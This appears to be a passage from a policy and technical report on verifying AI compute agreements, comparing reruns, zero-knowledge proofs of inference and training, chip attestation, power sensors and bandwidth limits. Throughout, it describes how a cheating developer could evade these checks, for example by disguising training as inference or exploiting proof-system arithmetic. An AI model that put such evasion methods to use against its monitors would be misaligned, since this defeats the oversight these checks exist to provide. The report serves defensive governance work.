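A verifier could abuse such a procedure to spy on the developer, because each failed check leads to a step that exposes more of the developer's records. If the verifier rigged its machine to block verdicts repeatedly, human assessors could gain access to those records within two months on the timetable suggested earlier. Playing the dispute game inside the sealed room would help, because it could show which machine had departed from the agreed arithmetic before any person saw the data. If the verifier's machine was at fault, the verifier should lose the right to take the case further.

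The developer with the ten-line secret could still reasonably refuse every option that involves somebody else's computer. Until zero-knowledge proofs are practical for such cases, an agreement could count these refusals towards the yearly allowance suggested earlier for unexplained failures.

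## Cryptographic proofs as the alternative

Every rerun puts the developer's secrets on a machine someone else controls. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer does all the computing itself and hands over a file. Anyone can use the file to verify that a committed program, run on committed data, gave the stated output, and the file reveals nothing else about the data.

A checker can verify a cryptographic proof without knowing the right answer in advance, so no honest party has to rerun the work. The agreement also doesn't need a technical referee, since every government can run the checking program and get the same verdict, even years later. But a proof covers only the computation it is about. It doesn't show that the developer declared all its work or that the program was one the agreement should allow, and somebody still has to decide what happens when a developer fails to produce a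 proof.

### How a short check can cover a long computation

A test named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how checking can take less work than computing. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 2), then B × r is (17, 23), and A × (B × r) is (63, 143). C × r is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the developer had claimed 23 instead of 22, C × r would be (65, 143) and the claim would fail.

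For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this test takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than the full product. Proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around to zero at a large prime p, like the hours on a clock. A false product then passes the test with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in two billion for the prime used in some recent systems.

Modern proof systems apply random tests of this kind to a whole model. The developer commits to every intermediate result, and the tests check random combinations of these results, with extra random numbers added to hide what the answers would reveal. The developer derives the random choices from a hash of its own commitments, so no checker has to be present to ask questions. Most of the overhead comes from the number of intermediate results. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion numbers to commit to for one text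 of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters.

### What FlashProve achieved

In 2024 a system called zkLLM proved single passes through language models of up to 13 billion parameters, taking up to 15 minutes for each. When Arun and colleagues presented Verde in 2025, they wrote that cryptographic proofs require at least 10,000 times as much compute as the computation itself.

Anthropic's FlashProve, published on 2 November 2026, brought the ratio below 100. It proves that a committed model produced a given reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules that slow AI development. The figures below are from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

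| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
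| Commitment to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |

At this speed, proving a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds on one chip and costs half a cent at $2 per chip-hour. Proving the 3,000 requests that the verifier checks each day would take the developer less than eight hours on one chip. The verifier could check all the proofs on a single processor thread in about 17 hours.

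The ratio of 72 may overstate the overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes it as a multiple of the time for prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. A model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, so writing takes longer per token, and the ratio of proving time to writing time is probably lower.

FlashProve is more seriously limited in what it checks. Solberg explains that by default each proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens but checks only the next token. FlashProve also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Chatbots usually choose at random among likely tokens, and FlashProve cannot check that choice. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion. A reply that the operator cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

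Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token of a reply, including random choices and the point at which the reply stops. It handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same computation on Solberg's serving software. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a model's secret weights. A verifier asking for 3,000 proofs a day would reach that number within a week.

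### Why sampling narrows the cost gap

If the developer proves only a random sample of its work, the extra computing is

extra cost = share of the work proved × cost ratio

At a ratio of 80, proving one token in 10,000 adds 0.8% to the cost of inference.

| Method | Cost ratio | Extra cost for one token in 10,000 | Extra cost for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
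| Proof at about FlashProve's cost | 80 | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| Proof at the 2025 estimate | 10,000 | 100% | 1% |

A verifier can check large fleets with much smaller samples. In the earlier fleet with 17 billion requests a day, proving the 3,000 that the verifier checks would have added only about 0.2% to the fleet's compute, even if each proof took 10,000 times as much compute as the inference itself. The high ratio of proving to inference compute in 2025 was therefore a weaker objection to spot checks than it seemed, although no system could yet prove inference by a model as large as Maverick in a reasonable time.

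An extra 0.8% also creates a problem for compute accounting. For the 100,000 chips in the earlier ledger, 0.8% of a year's work is enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The chips that produce the proofs would need network taps too, to check that they output only proofs.

The formula assumes that proving one token takes 80 times as much computation as generating it, and researchers have not settled whether that figure is right. A model calculates each new token from numbers called keys and values, stored for every earlier token. If the proof must also cover those numbers, proving the last token of a 10,000-token conversation means proving all 10,000 tokens. Proving one in every 10,000 tokens this way would take 80 times the fleet's total computing power.

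One remedy is to sample whole conversations instead of single tokens. Each proof then checks all 10,000 tokens, and proving one conversation in 10,000 brings the overhead back to 0.8%. FlashProve's default setting loses this benefit because it does the work for the whole window but checks only one token.

Alternatively, the developer could commit to the keys and values as the model produces them, then prove only one step, from the stored numbers to the next token. For a long conversation, this would take thousands of times less computation, but it would let a cheating operator store more hidden data. In Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the keys and values take up about half a megabyte per token, while the token itself takes up about two bytes. An operator that disguised hidden work as unproved inference steps could therefore store more than 200,000 times as much data in each step as the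 tokens alone would allow. Single-step proofs would need more checks, or limits on where the keys and values can go.

Song goes further and samples the individual operations behind a reply. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every reply, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering both limits to 10% would take 6.6 times as much proving. Such sampling might deter a company from secretly switching to a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for a treaty that must rule out hidden training.

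### Whole numbers instead of rounded ones

The Freivalds test fails on ordinary AI arithmetic. A × (B × r) and C × r add numbers in different orders, so rounding can make them differ even when C is correct. FlashProve and Sable avoid the problem by proving the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

That version doesn't always give the same answer as the 16-bit model. According to Solberg, FlashProve's whole-number model picks a different top-scoring token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable, the figure is 13.7% on a 32-billion-parameter model. The effect on quality seems modest, since two other models stayed within two percentage points of their 16-bit versions on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But an honest 500-token reply from the 16-bit model would almost never match the whole-number model at every token.

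A developer could serve the whole-number version to its customers, which would make exact proofs possible but require new serving software and reduce accuracy somewhat. Alternatively, it could keep its current model and ask the verifier to accept approximate matches, which would allow the same small manipulations that a tolerance allows in reruns. Song adds that an honest provider would sometimes be unable to produce a proof, and that each failure would reveal something about the model's hidden calculations.

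### A blueprint for proving training

Training is much harder to prove because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the optimizer, over hundreds of thousands of steps. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that this overhead comes from how existing systems work, not from a basic limit. Under their plan, the developer would commit to everything but prove only what an auditor challenges.

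Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the dataset and a detailed description of the training procedure. During training, taps hash the messages between machines, and the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. The auditor has committed to a random seed beforehand and reveals it only after the developer can no longer change these hashes. The seed determines which steps the developer has to prove.

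The developer then reruns each chosen step on its own chips and feeds the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a public checking program on secret data and proves that the program accepted it. The program reproduces the chips' 16-bit and 32-bit operations exactly, including the rounding, so nobody has to convert the model to whole numbers. It recalculates 4,605 random entries of each matrix product instead of running the Freivalds test. If 1% of the entries were false, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10^-20.

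Most of the plan's figures are estimates.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training reproducible | 1.6–8.2% extra time | Measured with 7 billion parameters on eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for an optimised routine; a simpler one takes 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | Less than 0.1% | Estimated |
| Proving the challenged work | 0.33% of the training budget | Estimated |
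| Total burden on training | About 2–10% | Sum of one measurement and several estimates |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

The saving comes mostly from proving only a small part of the training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full training step of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. In their example, a $100 million run has 100,000 steps, so each step costs $1,000 to compute and 14 times as much to prove. Proving every step would cost $1.4 billion. They propose proving ten full steps and about 10,600 smaller pieces for $326,000, which means a single forbidden batch has at most an 11% chance of falling in a challenged step.

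The plan suits compute limits better. Each proof carries a running total of the declared training compute:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t

The proof fails if the total exceeds the limit the developer committed to. If a developer tried to hide extra training by using twice as much data as it declared, about half of the steps would contain undeclared data, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit alone would cost only $15,000 to $25,000. The running total still leaves out any run the developer never declared.

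The estimate of 36 months looks optimistic. The blueprint doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres or the traffic between chips inside one machine. These are large gaps, since frontier developers rely heavily on the first two. No one has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in its original arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' first target is a model with one million parameters, about 400,000 times fewer than Meta's model has, and they say that a basic obstacle at that size would force them to redesign the protocol.

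*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by proving a result of training instead of the training itself. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This could show that a model's perplexity stayed above an agreed limit without revealing the weights. The prototype took 131 seconds for the parts of a 13-billion-parameter model that it covers. The proof does not show what data the developer used or how much compute the training took.

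### Faulty proofs and visible designs

A proof system catches only the errors that violate its equations. If its arithmetic wraps around to zero at 7, then 12 becomes 5, and a cheat could claim that 3 × 4 is 5 without violating the equation. Sable's arithmetic wraps around at a prime of about two billion, and Solberg had to show that no step in the model produces a number large enough to wrap around.

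If the designers forget one such rule, a cheater can produce false proofs that pass every time, no matter how many random checks are added. To reduce this risk, FlashProve's designers proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them. Two rival states could each write their own checking program and rerun a few proved records in the sealed room.

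Zero-knowledge proofs may also reveal the model's design. Liang and colleagues' method hides the weights but makes the architecture public, so it wouldn't help the developer whose secret is ten lines of code. The training blueprint keeps the description of the training procedure private and would reveal little more than the number of layers and the approximate size of the model. But then nobody outside the company can judge whether the procedure is acceptable, and the agreement could enforce only rules that a checking program can test, such as a limit on FLOP.

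### Proofs and dispute games on the six conditions

| Condition | Dispute game | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is checkable | Works for any program both sides can rerun | Works only for programs that engineers have adapted to a proof system |
| The record is complete | Needs taps and compute accounting | Needs taps and compute accounting |
| Honest runs agree | The challenger's chips must match the developer's results | The developer must match its own record, or serve a whole-number model |
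| Somebody honest reruns the work | At least one party must | Nobody has to |
| Both sides accept the referee | Technical and political referees | Political referee, plus trust in the proof system |
| Secrets stay safe | The challenger's machine sees everything | Weights and data stay with the developer, but the design may not |

A proof is no better than a rerun on completeness, and it can be slightly weaker evidence of what a particular chip did. Song points out that a proof shows the provider has a valid computation, but not which chip performed it. A developer could use its chips for something else and compute the valid version later on another machine. Only the taps' record of when the reply left the building would limit this.

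Proofs do make it much easier to find a checker. A country like Australia could check thousands of inference proofs a day on ordinary computers, without needing American or Chinese chips.

When something goes wrong, a dispute game is more informative than a cryptographic proof. The game finds the operation where two results diverge, but an auditor can't tell from a missing proof whether the developer cheated, lost a file or had a chip fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 silent chip errors in a run the size of Meta's. If an auditor challenged a step with one of these errors, an honest developer couldn't prove it, and the dispute would go to the political referee.

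The two methods could also work together. After a dispute game has narrowed a disagreement to one sum of 16,384 products, the developer could prove that sum instead of showing the referee the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 90 equations per product, so the proof would need about 1.5 million equations for the arithmetic, which they expect one chip to handle in under two seconds. The challenger would still have to do its rerun in the sealed room, but no person or machine outside that room would need to see any part of the model.

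## Trusted chips, sensors and physical limits as the alternative

Cryptographic proofs and reruns cover only the jobs that the developer declares, so evidence about undeclared work has to come from the hardware. The chips could sign a record of everything they compute. Inspectors could also attach sensors to the chips, or change the wiring so that the chips can't easily train a large model together.

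### Chips that certify their own work

Most proposals of the first kind rely on secure boot, which makes a chip run only system software that an approved party has signed. The chip also stores a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages so that others can check their origin. Baker and colleagues describe how the system software could use this key to issue a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced a model or which model produced a reply. Engineers call this attestation. Because the system software controls what the chip does, it could also stop the operator from deleting a certificate or running a job without one, which would let a verifier check that the set of certificates is complete.

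Chips could also provide evidence of their location. In a method Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send a chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could use such evidence to show that they had not diverted chips to restricted buyers. But if an operator extracted the chip's private key, another machine could sign the replies in its place.

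Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, give these tasks to a second processor, called the guarantee processor. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, this processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. It can read, encrypt and sign all data that enters or leaves the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor needs a reliable clock and a secure source of random numbers. In some designs, the enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

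The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* suggests that such hardware could attest that a model had passed an evaluation without revealing anything else, or block training above a compute threshold unless the developer had a licence. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a new licence. Such a lock would work even in a data centre that inspectors never found, but whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's AI industry. As a compromise, the monitored state could use a few machines to license its own chips while the verifier watched those machines' communications, which would let the verifier see every licence but not refuse any.

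### Why a rival might doubt the certificates

A valid signature shows which key signed a certificate, but the certificate may still be false. The manufacturer usually decides which system software a chip accepts. If China were checking an American data centre full of Nvidia chips, an American company would therefore control the software that certified American compliance. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that control to the verifier. Even then, China would have to trust circuits it had neither designed nor made, and the sabotaged chip described earlier shows how hard it can be to find a hidden change in silicon.

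States already worry about foreign chips in their own data centres. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that when the US government allowed Nvidia and AMD to resume selling AI chips in China, the companies had to reassure the Chinese government that the chips posed no security risk. A government that hesitates to use a rival's chips has even more reason to doubt any certification those chips produce about the rival.

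Ordinary security flaws are a problem too. Baker and colleagues mention that in 2020 a graduate student used a laptop to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

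*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that chips don't need to withstand every attack, as long as inspectors would notice tampering. Relying on detection makes the enclosure easier to build but doesn't help against a flaw somebody added at the factory.

Estimates of when such chips could be ready vary. Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, think leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. A programme that began in December 2026 would therefore take five and a half to eight years, finishing between mid-2032 and late 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version of FlexHEG. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

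The shorter estimate leaves out the time needed to fit the devices to millions of chips, and neither includes the time rival governments would need to convince themselves that they could trust the hardware. Development also has to begin first, and *Can hardware save us from software* reports that there are no active FlexHEG projects, although a startup called Tamper Sec is developing physical protection for existing servers. Ansari warns that delay is also risky because these schemes depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that concentration may not last much longer than the development would take.

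### Measuring the current

A sensor on a power cable doesn't require anyone to trust the chip. In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Studies published since September have started to report them.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes an experiment with a coil clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. The coil was used to make 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Software then distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer's update of the weights, which draws less power than the rest of a training step.

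Four ways of disguising training as inference slowed the training by 28% to 69%. When trained on three of the disguises and tested on the fourth, the detector caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four disguises and 48–88% for the hardest. An extra rule aimed at the drop in power raised the last figure to at least 98%.

Kimpson designed a detector that learns what a chip's current looks like when the chip is idle or running declared inference, and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while a chip was idle, training or doing inference, and tried five ways to disguise training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows that contained prohibited training. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.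 It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

At that rate, the earlier fleet of 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. This estimate rests on a single alarm, so the true rate could be several times higher or much lower. A large training run would still stand out because it uses many chips at once. If 1,000 chips secretly started training together, about 500 would raise an alarm within three seconds, while the whole fleet would produce only nine or ten false alarms in that time. But an honest update to the serving software could set off thousands of alarms at once, so the verifier would need a new reference recording after each update.

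Those reference recordings are the weakest part of the method. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so that mistake would be obvious. But if the operator ran training while the verifier was making the recording, the detector could treat training as normal and miss hidden training later, without raising any alarms on declared work. It would be safer for the verifier to make the recording on matching chips in a room like the one used for reruns, where both sides could see which program was running.

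Sensors on every chip would also be much harder to install than a single power meter for a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses the rhythm of training to detect it from such a meter. In each training step, thousands of chips draw a lot of power while they compute together, then less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Its speed drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the method tracks the rhythm as it changes.

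In simulations without disguises, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate and a meter that took only two readings a second. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, a verifier with meters at 100 data centres would get about one false alarm every ten days.

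In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to get an equally good model by 93–267%. If this held for large models, a run of 10^25 FLOP would grow to between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP and be harder to hide from compute accounting.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so their results depend on how realistic their simulation is. The meter detects only a regular rhythm, so other computing with a similar cycle can trigger it, and it might miss training in which the chips aren't synchronised.

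### Taking out the fast network

A third approach is to make large training runs impractical. Like the limits on each job discussed earlier, it relies on training having to move far more data than inference does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. Plan A, the proposal for slowing AI development, would remove the fast network between racks.

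That wouldn't be enough by itself. A rack of 72 chips with a 400-gigabit link each can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second over the fast network, but racks also have an ordinary network for customers' requests and files, which may carry about one terabyte a second. Text needs far less. At four bytes per token, a rack writing a million tokens a second would send four megabytes a second, so a limit of 10 megabytes a second might be enough.

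Suppose a developer wants to train a model with a trillion weights. Each step takes ten seconds of computing, after which every rack sends an update of one byte per weight, or one terabyte. For simplicity, the racks don't compute while they send.

| Connection for each rack | Time to send an update | Total time compared with computing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network, 3.6 terabytes a second | 0.3 seconds | 1.03 times |
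| Ordinary network, 1 terabyte a second | 1 second | 1.1 times |
| Ordinary network limited to 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 10,000 times |
| Same limit, with heavily compressed updates every 30 steps | 46 minutes | 10 times |

The last row shows why training methods that communicate little seriously threaten this approach. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges compressed changes. The table uses the compression and exchange interval from Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model. Its developers trained only about 20 copies in parallel, whereas a frontier data centre would need thousands, and nobody has shown publicly how well the method works at that scale. If it worked, a run of 10^26 FLOP on the fleet of 100,000 chips would take almost ten months instead of 29 days, which is a useful delay but doesn't prevent the run. Memory wipes could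 slow such methods further by limiting how much each group can learn between exchanges.

A stricter limit would slow training more but would start to affect customers. One stream of high-definition video takes about a megabyte a second, so ten streams would use a rack's whole allowance. Loading the 810 gigabytes of weights in Meta's model would take more than 22 hours. The operator would therefore need an exception for approved weights, and somebody would have to check the weights' hashes to stop the operator from using the exception for training.

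Training that fits inside one group isn't affected. At the rate Meta's chips sustained, 128 chips would take more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about seven and a half months. Groups of this size would therefore suit a 10^25 FLOP limit much better than a 10^24 FLOP limit.

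How far it is worth slowing training also depends on how many chips escape monitoring. Plan A's optimistic estimate is that 0.1% of the world's AI compute would. If the rules slowed training on all other chips a thousandfold, the hidden 0.1% could do about as much training as the rest combined. Beyond that point, finding hidden chips would help more than slowing the monitored ones further.

Bandwidth limits could probably be ready before the other two approaches. Scher and Thiergart expect them to need only minor changes to existing technology. The verifier has to trust its inspectors and the device that limits the traffic, but not the AI chips. Inspectors can see whether somebody has removed a cable, but they would also have to look for hidden cables.

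### What each method adds to reruns

| Method | What it can show | What the verifier has to trust | Can it cover undeclared work? | How close it is to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | The exact output of a declared job | Its own machines and the recorded traffic | No | Prototype for inference |
| Signed attestation | Which code, data and model each job used | The chip's designer, factory and private key | Yes, on chips with the feature | Limited versions exist; secure ones may take years |
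| Current sensors | Whether the activity looks like training | The sensor and its reference recording | Yes, on monitored chips | Tests on single chips and in simulations |
| Bandwidth limits | That chips can't easily train together | Inspectors and the limiting device | Yes, but they only slow it | Needs minor changes to existing technology |

Sensors and bandwidth limits apply even to jobs the operator hasn't declared, but they reveal little about a job's content. A meter can't distinguish an approved model from an unapproved one of the same size, or a filtered dataset from one that includes papers on engineering viruses. Rerunning the job can reveal both differences, if the job is in the record.

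A verifier can use sensors to decide what to rerun. If a chip's electrical current suggests it was training when it was logged as answering customers, the verifier can challenge the records for that chip and time. If the rerun matches the records, the alarm was probably false, though the chip may have done other work alongside the declared job. If a chip was declared idle, there is no job to rerun, so the sensor provides the main evidence.

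### Six layers

Baker and colleagues would combine these methods instead of choosing one. They describe six layers of verification:

1. security features built into AI chips;
2. network taps;
3. analog sensors, such as power meters;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

Each full layer is meant to be able to verify an agreement on its own. It therefore has to check that declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

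Re-execution is used mainly in the third layer, where reruns check the declared jobs and sensors supply the measurements for compute accounting. Further tests, run on chips the verifier trusts, show whether the models meet the rules. Inspectors track chips from the factory to find hidden data centres.

In this scheme, network taps are a separate layer. Taps that captured all the traffic between chips could verify jobs on their own, but engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Taps farther from the chips capture less traffic and would mainly supplement reruns. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead describes a system that uses reruns to check what the taps record, so the two are not independent checks.

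Several imperfect layers are strong together if they are independent. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape all six with probability (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. But a hidden data centre would have no taps, meters or reruns. If its chips also lacked a lock and inspectors hadn't tracked them, only the three layers that depend on people would remain. The chance of escape would then rise to (1/2)³, or 12.5%, and higher still if a small, loyal team could keep the secret from all three.

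A larger team is more likely to include someone who reveals a violation. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3. If each member of a team that size had a 0.5% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 93%, compared with 22% for a team of 50. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could let smaller teams develop models, which would weaken these layers just as the technical ones were becoming ready.

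For now, the layers that depend on people are the easiest to introduce because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the other three layers until researchers solve many of the remaining problems. Amodo is also working on power analysis alongside its inference pilot, so it could test whether the technical methods catch different kinds of cheating or all miss the same ones.
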